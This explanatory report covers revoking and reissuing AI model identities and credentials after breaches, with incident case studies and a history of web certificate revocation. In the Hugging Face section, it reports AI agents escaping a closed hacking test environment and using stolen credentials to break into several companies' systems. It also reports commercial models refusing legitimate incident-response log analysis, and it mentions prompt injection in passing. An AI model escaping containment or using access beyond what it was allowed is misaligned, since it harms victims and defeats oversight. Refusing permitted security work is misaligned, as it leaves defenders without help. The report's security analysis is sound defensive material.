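# Revoking and reissuing an AI model's identity after a compromise

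## What identifies an AI model and what can leak

An AI model's identity is what people and other computers recognise it by: its name, the file of numbers that makes it up, the instructions it runs under, its cryptographic keys and its behaviour. Any of these can leak or otherwise reach someone unauthorised, and revoking and reissuing the identity is the repair that follows. A *credential* is whatever a party presents to prove an identity or a permission, such as a key, token or certificate. *Revocation* means declaring a credential invalid before it expires, so that others refuse it. *Reissue* means giving the legitimate holder a new credential to replace the revoked one.

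When a provider, the organisation that trains or serves a model and vouches for its identity, learns that somebody has copied something belonging to the model, it needs to know what it can cancel and how everyone else will recognise the real model afterwards. Both depend on what the thief took. The provider can replace a stolen login key and carry on much as before, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the model, even if it issues a new name or number.

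### Weights, keys and signatures

A model consists of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, even without the provider's consent. An operator usually gives the model a *system prompt*, a standing text that sets its role and limits. An *agent* is a running AI system that uses tools and acts for someone, such as by booking travel or changing code. Agents usually hold their own credentials, and many keep memory files from one task to the next.

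A *hash* is a short value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. A *weight hash* is the hash of a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights file can compute its hash and compare it with the one the provider published to check whether their file matches the provider's. This guards against alteration but not against copying, because a perfect copy has the same hash.

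The owner of a cryptographic key pair keeps one key secret and publishes the other. The owner uses the secret key to compute a *digital signature* over a file or message. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed the file or message since. A provider's *signing key* is the secret key it uses to sign a model, a statement or an output.

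A public key is only a long number, though, and a *relying party* (whoever checks a credential and acts on the result) has to know whose number it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. A *certificate authority* is the organisation that signs the certificate after some checking.

An *access token* is a string issued by a service that lets whoever holds it do certain things for a limited time. An API key is a simpler version, often with no expiry date. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such keys "do not prove identity", because any person or program that obtains one can use it. Newer schemes tie the token to a secret key and require a fresh signature from that key for each request, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

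The last is *attestation*, a signed statement, often made by hardware, about which software or model is running where. Without it, a remote customer knows only that whoever answered has the right key.

### Five carriers of identity

| What others recognise | Who vouches for it | Secret or trait | Cheap to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered name | A registry, or a certificate authority for a web domain | Neither: a public label | Yes to register, no to make familiar |
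| Weight hash | The provider, by publishing or signing it | A trait of the file, open to all | Any edit to the weights changes it, but a stolen copy keeps the old one |
| System prompt and memory | The operator who wrote or stored them | Often confidential, but no proof of anything | The prompt yes, a long memory less so |
| Keys and tokens | The certificate authority or service that issued them | Secrets | Yes |
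| Behaviour | Nobody, until someone tests it | A trait of the model | No: it takes retraining, and stolen copies still behave as before |

A name alone doesn't prove a model's identity, since anyone can type it into a request. Registration adds some evidence, but less than people tend to assume. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DNS*, a proposal for a worldwide index of agents, that a web certificate shows who owns a domain but nothing about an agent's code or behaviour.

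The weight hash identifies the exact file but does not distinguish between the parties who run it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes it as a "partial identifier" because two agents that start from the same release share one hash. Also, customers who reach a model over the internet never hold the weights, so they cannot compute the hash themselves and must rely on the provider's word or on an attestation.

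Prompts and memory files shape an agent's behavior but don't prove its identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent whose lasting values and goals are stored in a text file called SOUL.md. Someone who copies such a file can give another model the same persona. The survey places most identity-related weaknesses at this configuration level, in which it also includes an agent's tool permissions and assigned credentials. An attacker can abuse all of these without changing the model's weights.

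Keys and tokens are the only carriers of a model's identity that engineers designed to be replaced, but organisations often make them harder to replace by sharing them between agents. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. Revoking a shared key also stops every legitimate agent that uses it. Investigators reading the logs cannot tell from the key alone which agent the thief was imitating.

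A model's behaviour can help identify it, because some regularities persist across many answers. A *model fingerprint*, which is a test of a model's behaviour or internals that shows which model it is or derives from, can draw on these regularities. Otsuka and colleagues hold that behaviour cannot serve as an identity signal at all, because the same prompt may lead to different actions on different runs. That is surely right for logging in, since no service should admit an agent because one answer sounds familiar, but it is too strong as a general claim.

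The column on secrets and traits matters most for recovery. A secret identifies its holder because nobody else has it, so the owner can recover from a leak by issuing a new one. A trait identifies a thing because it is hard to change, so the owner cannot replace it after somebody copies it. People whose fingerprints leak from a database have the same problem.

### What cancelling a credential does

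Cancelling a credential changes what others accept. It does not remove a copy from the thief.

Suppose an intruder steals an API key and a set of model weights from the same server. Once the provider revokes the key, services that check it will reject the intruder, and the key is useless without their acceptance. The intruder can still use the weights, because running a model requires nobody's acceptance. The provider can withdraw its signature from the stolen release, and parties that check signatures will then decline to install it, but the intruder already knows where the file came from and has no reason to check.

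Even for keys, revocation works only if the service checks for it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe this dependence in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, which covers a national identity system for agents in China that they helped to build. When a service demands accountability, the agent makes a new signed proof for each call, and a revocation takes effect the next time the service verifies a proof. Other services may accept calls without any proof, and revoking the credential has no effect there. The *exposure window*, the time during which a thief can still use a stolen credential, therefore closes at different times for different services.

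### Three separate aims

Proving an AI model's identity can have any of three aims, and evidence that serves one can be worthless for another.

When a customer wants proof that a service is the official model, the provider is willing to cooperate, so signatures, certificates and attestations can all help. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that current login mechanisms authenticate the "container" (a token, a certificate or a signed description) and not the weights and prompt inside it. A thief with the signing key can therefore pass the check using a substitute model, while a thief with a perfect copy of the weights but no key fails it. One framework in their survey tries to tie the identity document to the model by including a hash of the model's parameters, so that any modification of the model invalidates the document. This catches a substitute if someone trustworthy measures the model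 that is actually running, but every update requires a new identity document.

A provider may instead want to prove that a suspect model is a copy of its own. Keys and certificates don't help here, because a thief who offers a stolen model under another name won't attach the provider's signature to it. The provider has to rely on the model's traits. If it can access the suspect model's weights, it can compare their hash with the hash of its own model's weights. Matching hashes show that the model is a copy, but changing a single number in the weights makes the hashes differ, and the provider then needs a model fingerprint.

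The third aim is to prove that an agent is allowed to act. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, divides this into two checks. The service must authenticate the agent's software as a trusted client, and it must authenticate the human user and record which permissions that user meant to delegate. Neither check establishes the other. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) similarly argues that a service that knows which software sent a request still has little basis for deciding whether to allow it, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

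Separating these aims shows what each leak damages. If only the weights leak, customers can still verify the official service and agents' permissions still hold, but the provider has to trace the copies. If the signing key leaks, customers can no longer trust signatures made with it, but the provider can still recognise copied models as well as before. A leaked agent token compromises only permissions, unless the thief uses it to reach something more valuable.

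An agent can also be compromised without anything leaking. An attacker can take control of it mid-task by planting instructions in text it reads (*prompt injection*). Otsuka and colleagues observe that every cryptographic check still passes, because the token's signature is valid and the model hash matches. No credential has been stolen, but the operator may still need to revoke the agent's credentials to stop it.

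### From "IDs for AI Systems" to national registers

The idea of an identifier designed for AI systems took shape in 2024, when *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues) proposed IDs for *instances* of a system. An instance is roughly one chat session with one user. The proposal drew on aircraft tail numbers and product serial numbers, which let an investigator trace a particular aeroplane or toaster and look up its history. Each ID would hold an identifier and a set of attributes, such as the system's documentation and a record of past incidents. The identifier would have one part shared by all instances of the system and one part unique to the instance. A fine-tuned version of the system (one trained further) would get a new shared part, with a link back to the original.

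Chan and colleagues named three attacks. In tampering, the attacker alters an ID on its way to the recipient. In ID spoofing, the attacker makes up an ID and attributes it to a trusted author. In instance spoofing, the attacker uses a genuine ID for a different system. Encrypted connections protect against tampering, and signatures protect against made-up IDs. To prevent the reuse of genuine IDs, they suggest binding each ID cryptographically to particular outputs. All of these defenses depend on the signing key being safe, because a thief who has it can sign and bind IDs just as the owner can.

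Chan and colleagues discussed compromised IDs only briefly, as part of their discussion of misuse. They wrote that everyone who can access a compromised ID should ideally learn of the compromise, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence, because innocent users may be blamed for what an impostor did. Getting the news to everyone is the problem that revocation has to solve. They recommended only limited experiments and left for later the systems that people run themselves without a provider, which include stolen weights running on private hardware.

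Most of the later proposals concern agents and their permissions. Raskar and colleagues designed an index that would point to signed descriptions of each agent. Its design targets are credentials that last under five minutes and revocation in under a second. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents an open specification that connects an agent's name to a web domain, certificates and a public log of registrations. The published specifications are still drafts.

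In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from February, asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The planned project would at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources, although one would expect to find impostors among them. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of them, but the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), still lists the work as soliciting comments. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa said in August that the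 federal government also lacks a unified way to establish agents' identities across agencies.

China has gone further, both in setting standards and in building a system. In June 2026 its market regulator released seven national standards for connecting agents, including a unified identity system, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). Sina's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) describes them as guidance documents. A separate system, described by He and colleagues, binds each agent's key pair to a verified person or company. The Ministry of Public Security holds the legal identity and the State Information Center holds the link to the agent, so neither can identify the owner alone, though the state could by compelling both. The system's builders planned to launch it publicly in the third quarter of 2026, and their paper, written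 before then, contains no measurements from use.

Estonia announced in June 2026 that it would give AI agents ID numbers. Stan (2026) explains in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* that this would spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity. Some newspapers interpreted the plan as a grant of legal rights, but Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation*, a personal commentary, that it extends Estonia's existing arrangements for identity and delegated authority to agents and does not make them legal persons.

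If an agent has its own number, the owner can cancel that number after a leak and keep everything else. The effect of canceling an identifier depends on what it names, which standards-writers have not settled. At the late-2026 San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, Flanagan heard participants discuss how imprecise OAuth, the most common standard for delegated access, has been about whether a client identifier means a piece of software or one running instance of it. If it means the software, revoking it after one agent is compromised shuts out every other agent that runs the same program.

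## Working out what was taken

An operator can cancel only the credentials it knows about, so recovery begins with a list of everything the intruder reached. The operator then sorts the list by how quickly it can replace each item.

| Replaceable | Examples | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|
| At once | API keys, access tokens, passwords, service accounts (accounts that programs use instead of people) | A string that is worthless wherever services check for revocation |
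| Slowly | Signing keys that many relying parties trust, driving licences, keys that belong to customers | Something that works until everyone concerned has switched to the replacement |
| Never | Weights, training data, source code, chat transcripts, dates of birth | A complete copy, for good |

The three groups call for different standards of evidence. Replacing an API key usually takes little work, so it makes sense to do it whenever the intruder could have read the key, even if no log shows that they did. With weights or a customer's chat history, the operator has to find out whether the intruder copied them, because the only responses left are to warn people and limit what the thief can do with the copy.

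### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder took control of the machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and server clusters, and over a weekend moved into several internal clusters. It reached some internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company was still checking whether the intruder had also reached customers' or partners' data.

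Hugging Face also checked for tampering. It found no sign of it in public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. This check belongs in any inventory of a model's identity, because an intruder who can alter a public model file can give everyone who later downloads it a different model under the trusted name.

The company closed the two weaknesses, removed the intruder, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It then began rotating secrets more widely as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. The intruder had already read the internal datasets, which these steps could not undo.

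Hugging Face had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, to find out which credentials the intruder had touched. AI agents rebuilt the timeline and listed the credentials in hours, rather than the days the company would have expected. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before they need it.

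Hugging Face could not identify the intruder from the log. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had run the attack, but not which model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype during a test of hacking ability. The models had escaped a closed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software the environment relied on.

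The agents had no identity of their own to show, and the attack didn't require one. They used stolen credentials, so they appeared to the services they entered as the accounts' owners. A register of agents would have changed little here, since an intruder with a valid stolen credential has no reason to present its own ID as well. Hugging Face learned the model's name because the operator investigated and came forward, which a criminal group would have been very unlikely to do.

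Hugging Face could revoke its credentials without knowing any of this, but the full extent of the damage became known only with help from the operator, OpenAI. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also ran code through an entry point that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. There was no credential to revoke in that case, so the customer had to close the entry point. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, which no victim could have done.

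### Fireworks AI, October 2026

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, where customers had stored API keys and tokens, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's reconstruction from the companies' notices. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it reported that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

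By then, Fireworks had suffered a second intrusion. A cloud company that hosted its research machines had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

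According to the company's bulletin, as reported in 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, removed unneeded account privileges, and blocked the creation of new unauthorised credentials. It had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. The company found no impact on the service through which customers use models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026).

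The published accounts of the second intrusion do not show that the first round of rotation failed. The second intruder came in through a supplier, and David notes that Fireworks has not said how its internal credentials leaked. Customers could replace the stolen secrets, but whoever had copied the datasets and unfinished weights still had them.

### How the damage spread to Uber, Notion and Cursor

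Three of Fireworks' customers traced their own incidents to the company, but David points out that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three.

Uber had set up cloud storage where its supplier, Fireworks, could work on Uber's data. Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026) reports from Uber's filings that an intruder entered the storage on 7 October with Fireworks' credentials. The intruder took images of driving licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers, and the breach affected 149,346 people. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that Uber's monitoring raised no alert because the credentials were valid. Fireworks told Uber of the theft on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection and deleted or changed the credentials. Claims Journal's *Uber Says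 US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) reports that Uber established on 13 October that the intruder had used the credentials to reach personal data.

The intruder entered Uber's storage a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials. This does not prove that Fireworks overlooked a credential or cancelled it late, because containing an intrusion takes time. But Uber lost two days in which it could have cut the connection itself. Uber's new credentials protect the storage area from now on, but they do not help the drivers whose data was taken. A state can eventually issue a new licence, but the stolen dates of birth will stay correct. Uber offered the drivers credit monitoring and had found no misuse of the data by mid-November.

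Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had to revise its list within a week. Its advisory, Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), gives this timeline:

- On 2 November Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data.
- Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November.
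- On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data as well.
- On 8 November Notion received the affected dataset and found transcripts of customers' chats with its AI. It contacted the customers on 9 November.

Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. But people paste passwords and API keys into chats, and an API key works even if the transcript doesn't name its owner. Notion told affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted, since it could not replace those issued by other services. Deleting the data from Fireworks' systems helped only against later intrusions.

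Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, and it suffered the longest chain of thefts. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the company describes each link:

1. The intruder obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. It opened a storage area with *agent traces*, which are records of what coding agents read, wrote and ran.
2. A small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had blacked out. The intruder used these to enter online tools that Cursor's staff worked with.
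3. In those tools the intruder found archived source code, customer support emails and further credentials, some of which users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October the intruder used one of the stolen credentials to place doctored copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where Cursor's marketplace for extensions would serve them to users.

The doctored copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Anthropic had not lost or published anything. To exploit Anthropic's name, the intruder needed only to control the place where people downloaded the extension.

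Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials in the exposed data. That share is a poor measure of the danger, because one credential can give access to a tool that holds many others. The first key was read-only, but an inventory that listed it as harmless would have been wrong.

Cursor deactivated Fireworks' key, began revoking credentials, and cut off any further access it found. It replaced every exposed credential it had found, starting with the riskiest, and then all other credentials in use across its internal systems. It emailed affected customers a list of the specific keys to replace and asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them. The intruder had not reached the keys Cursor uses to sign its releases, so users could still trust updates to the editor. The last activity Cursor saw was an attempt on 1 November, which it blocked. The copied traces, emails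 and source code remain outside Cursor's control.

### Braintrust, May 2026

Braintrust, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI systems, stores its customers' API keys so that its software can call models on their behalf. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, the company found that an intruder had entered one of its cloud accounts and probably gained access to those keys. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company locked the account, restricted access to related systems and rotated its internal credentials. Only the customers or the model companies could cancel the customers' keys.

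Braintrust emailed its customers on 5 May and recommended that all of them replace the keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* gives the instructions, which were to delete or revoke the old keys, enter new ones, and check the timestamps to confirm the change. A new timestamp is weak evidence that the old key has stopped working, because it shows only that Braintrust now holds a newer one. The thief can keep using the old key until the customer also revokes it at the model company that issued it.

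By then Braintrust had confirmed one affected customer, and three more had reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models. Jaime Blasco of the security firm Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool a company adopts becomes a "credential warehouse".

### Stolen access for resale

Spikes in usage are the typical sign of *LLMjacking*. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, defines this as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials or exposed entry points. The practice became publicly known in May 2024 and has since grown into a market where criminals sell access to models that somebody else pays for. Fireworks links the October attacks to a group in this trade, but Bot Mutiny could not check that claim.

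A thief who steals an API key doesn't obtain the model's weights. Customers who call the model still reach the genuine one, and the model company accepts the stolen key as valid and bills its owner. Revoking the key can end this kind of theft completely, so the damage depends almost entirely on how long the key keeps working after it is stolen.

In some incidents, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total before anyone revoked the access, according to Google and its incident-response firm, Mandiant. These figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) and are quoted by Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that the victims Mandiant helped were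 in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, in industries from banking to transport. These cases were serious enough for companies to call in outside help, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss, but they show that a day's delay can be expensive.

Some groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to others who resell it. By the time a victim notices the charges, several people may hold the key, so pursuing any one of them would not stop the rest from using it.

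Cancelling the leaked key may not end the intruder's access. Red Sky Alliance describes a case that the security company Fortinet observed, in which someone used a leaked administrator key for an Amazon cloud account to create a new user and subscribe the account to AI models. A victim who replaced only the leaked key would have left the new user in place. The inventory therefore has to include whatever the intruder created.

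### Gaps in the companies' own accounts

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the companies involved, which hold the logs but also want to reassure customers and investors. Several called in outside investigators but chose which of the findings to publish.

The first reports tended to be too narrow. Fireworks initially saw no evidence of access to datasets but later found that the intruder had reached some. Notion's first batch of affected data contained nothing from customers, but the final one did. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October listed one doctored version of the extension, and the November update listed two. Investigators find more as they keep looking, so these changes don't suggest bad faith. But a relying party that acts on the first notice without reading later ones will probably miss something.

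A company's statement that it found no evidence of access is only as reliable as its logs. Uber's systems recorded no alarm during a real theft. Cursor does not say when the intruder obtained Fireworks' key or when Cursor deactivated it, so an outsider cannot calculate how long the key was usable. Nobody has published a count of the credentials that a rotation missed. The reports describe what companies did, but they cannot show how often such a rotation succeeds, and they leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

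### A triage procedure

The following order of work fits what happened in these cases.

1. Copy the logs to a place the intruder cannot alter, and establish the earliest time at which the intruder could have been inside.
2. Close the way in, and isolate or rebuild every machine the intruder controlled. If a stolen credential is running up charges or copying data, revoke it immediately, even if no replacement is ready.
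3. List every credential the intruder could have read. For each one, write down what it opens, search those places for more credentials, and repeat until a search finds nothing new.
4. Look for anything the intruder created or altered, such as new users, keys and permissions, or changed model files and software packages.
5. Sort the list into what you can replace at once, slowly or never. Start warning people about the last group while the rotation is still going on.
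6. Find out which programs and customers depend on each credential, and prepare its replacement.
7. Revoke the old credentials where they were issued, the most dangerous first. Then try each one to confirm that the service refuses it.
8. Tell everyone affected exactly which of their own keys to replace, and write again if the list grows.

An accident at the search company Lucidworks shows the risk of skipping the sixth step, which operators under pressure may want to do. Lucidworks (2026) reports that on 5 August a routine clean-up job began marking active integrations for deletion, which cancelled credentials that were still in use. It also invalidated the tokens behind AI agent widgets on customers' websites and the tools that collected usage data. The company stopped the job two days later. A hasty rotation can do the same damage. When a thief is spending $100,000 a day, the outage may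 well be the lesser harm, but the operator should know which services the rotation will stop.

A common error is to rotate credentials before removing the intruder, who can then read the new key if it goes onto a machine they still control. An operator can revoke a stolen key at any time, but has to wait for a clean machine before issuing the replacement. Uber and Notion managed this easily because they could do without Fireworks for a while. Cursor had to switch off some of its own services, well beyond what the evidence required, and restored each one once it was safe.

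Operators also overlook keys that their suppliers hold. A search of a company's own servers won't reveal every key it has given to others, so the company needs a record of those keys and of who at each supplier can confirm their deletion. The record should cover the supplier's suppliers where possible, since the second intruder at Fireworks came in through one. Restricting each key so that it works only from the supplier's network also helps. Cursor introduced such limits where it could, but only after the theft.

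Keys in logs, chats and agent traces are probably the easiest to miss, because nobody put them there on purpose. An agent that reads a configuration file may copy the password in it into its trace, and the trace may then go to a supplier as training data. Programs that scan text for likely keys can find many of these, and Cursor has since extended this scanning to all its code repositories and other internal data. Most of the stolen traces dated from 2025, so a credential that expired after an hour would have been useless to anyone who found it there a year later.

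## What web certificates show about revocation

A stolen credential stops working when it expires or when relying parties learn that its issuer has revoked it. The web has used both methods for decades, and researchers have measured the results across millions of certificates. Their findings apply directly to AI providers, because customers who call a model over the internet recognise the official service by its domain's certificate.

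When a browser connects to a website, the site sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The certificate includes a serial number and an expiry date. The browser accepts the certificate if the authority's signature on it leads back, often through an intermediate certificate, to an authority on a list that came with the browser or operating system. These checks don't show whether a thief also has the key. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), call this model "default-valid", meaning that a certificate is treated as valid until it expires unless the browser learns that the authority has revoked it.

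When a website's private key leaks, the site's owner has to notice the leak and ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. The authority has to publish the revocation, and the browser has to retrieve it and reject the certificate. The owner also needs a new key pair and a certificate for it. The web's protocols don't link these steps, so an owner can get a new certificate and never revoke the old one.

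### How the news reaches a browser

The oldest method is the *certificate revocation list* (CRL), a signed file in which an authority lists the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. Each certificate contains the address of the list on which it would appear. The browser has to download the whole list to look up one number, and the list can be large. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that the list for the median certificate was 51 KB and the largest list was 76 MB. Mass revocations make lists much larger. When the web-traffic company Cloudflare revoked all its customers' certificates at once in 2014, its certificate authority's list grew from 2 KB to 4.7 MB. Cloudflare had estimated that distributing so many revocations would cost about $400,000 a month.

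The *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP) lets the browser check a single certificate with the authority. The authority returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which the browser may keep for days. The authority can see from the query which site someone at the browser's internet address is visiting. The query also delays the connection, by a median of 100 milliseconds according to *CRLite*, a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

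*Stapling* moves the query to the website. The site regularly fetches the authority's signed answer about its own certificate and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate. This removes the delay and the privacy problem, but it relies on the server's cooperation. A thief who impersonates the site can leave the answer out, or attach an old "good" one until it expires. Owners could use a certificate flag called Must-Staple to tell browsers to require a stapled answer. However, ISRG, the nonprofit behind the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, reported that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested the flag.

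With *CRLite*, Mozilla compresses the authorities' revocation lists and sends the result to every desktop copy of Firefox, which checks certificates on the user's machine. The compression uses a filter, a compact data structure that tests whether a certificate has been revoked but sometimes matches a valid one by mistake. Mozilla knows which certificates exist from the *Certificate Transparency* logs, where authorities publicly record what they issue, so it can add a second filter that corrects the mistakes. Firefox downloads about 300 kB a day on average, whereas the roughly 3,000 original lists total 300 MB.

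| Method | Who learns of the revocation | How late, once the authority has published it | If the check cannot be made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Browsers that download the list | Hours to days, until the next download | Most browsers accept the certificate |
| OCSP | Browsers that ask about that certificate | Up to several days, while an old answer remains valid | Most browsers accept the certificate |
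| Stapling | Visitors whose browsers read the attached answer | Up to several days, while an old answer remains valid | The browser sends its own query or accepts the certificate |
| CRLite | Desktop Firefox users | About half a day, plus the time Mozilla needs to process the lists | Firefox uses the last set it downloaded |

According to Insufficient Coffee (2020), a blog that described the original design, CRLite cannot check a certificate that the authority chose not to log, or one from an authority whose revocation lists are missing or faulty.

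Google's Chrome also receives a list in advance, but it includes only selected revocations. Liu and colleagues found that the list held 0.35% of all revoked certificates, and Mozilla more recently put the share at about 1%, or 35,000 of four million. Selecting only the dangerous revocations is difficult because authorities don't reliably record which ones they are. About half of all revocations come without a reason, and the reasons that authorities do give are often vague or wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that even among entries related to the Heartbleed flaw, which exposed secret keys, only 1.18% gave key compromise as the reason.

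### Soft fail

If a browser gets no answer about whether a certificate has been revoked, the technical standard for certificates classes the status as "undetermined" and leaves it to the browser whether to open the page. Most browser makers chose to open it, a policy called *soft fail*, because otherwise a fault at one certificate authority would make all its customers' sites unreachable.

Soft fail copes with accidental failures, but an attacker can exploit it. To impersonate a site with its stolen key, a thief must first route the victim's traffic through their own machine, for instance by running the wireless network in a café. From there the thief can also block the browser's query to the authority. When no answer arrives, the browser accepts the revoked certificate and shows the user a normal page. The check still protects people against a thief who can redirect visitors to one site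 but cannot block their other traffic.

Liu and colleagues argue that browsers should refuse the certificate instead (*hard fail*). Browser makers object that the authorities' servers would then become single points of failure and targets for anyone wanting to take down many sites at once. Liu and colleagues reply that the servers' answers are signed files, which other companies can store and distribute like any other web content. CRLite avoids much of this dispute because Firefox sends no query that an attacker could block during the connection. An attacker could still block the updates, but would have to control the victim's network from before the revocation reached Firefox.

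Liu and colleagues built 244 test sites with different kinds of revoked certificates and unreachable authorities, then visited them with 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser passed every test in its default settings. Firefox ignored revocation lists, and Chrome on Apple computers made no live check of ordinary certificates. Only Internet Explorer 11 reliably rejected a site's own certificate when it could not get its revocation status. None of the mobile browsers checked whether certificates had been revoked. Those on Android requested stapled responses but ignored them, even when the response was "revoked".

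The study also describes a deadlock in which site owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers saw little point in checking because owners rarely revoked certificates.

These results are more than ten years old, and Firefox at least has changed since. But they are a warning to anyone who plans to rely on revocation, because users can't see whether a browser has checked if a certificate is revoked. Most customers of an AI provider call its models from their own programs, which may not check either. Presenting a program with a revoked certificate, as Liu and colleagues did in their tests, shows whether it checks.

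### What site owners did after Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many web servers use. It became public on 7 April 2014. Anyone could send a vulnerable server a malformed request and get back up to 64 KB of its memory, which might include the site's private key. The server kept no record of such requests, so owners could not tell whether somebody had taken their key. The safe course was to update OpenSSL, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old one. Almost everyone affected needed to take these steps from the same day, so researchers could measure how many did.

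Zhang and colleagues used weekly scans of the whole internet to track the certificates of the million most popular websites. To find servers that had been vulnerable but had since been updated, they looked for a combination of features that only OpenSSL offered. This method recognised 98% of the servers on a list of confirmed cases. Using it, they found 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked.

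A second team (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, *The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014) began testing the same million sites directly on 9 April and followed the ones that were still vulnerable that day.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Durumeric and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Certificates on servers that had ever been vulnerable | Sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement |
| Period | About three weeks | About a month |
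| Owner replaced the certificate | 26.7% | 10.1% |
| Of those who replaced it, also revoked the old one | 40% | 19% |
| Of those who replaced it, kept the same key | 4.1% | 14% |

The last two figures for Zhang and colleagues cover 36,781 replacements that they judged to be responses to Heartbleed, including some on servers not known to have been vulnerable. Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from which server owners they followed. The most careful owners had updated their servers by 9 April, so Durumeric and colleagues followed the slower ones.

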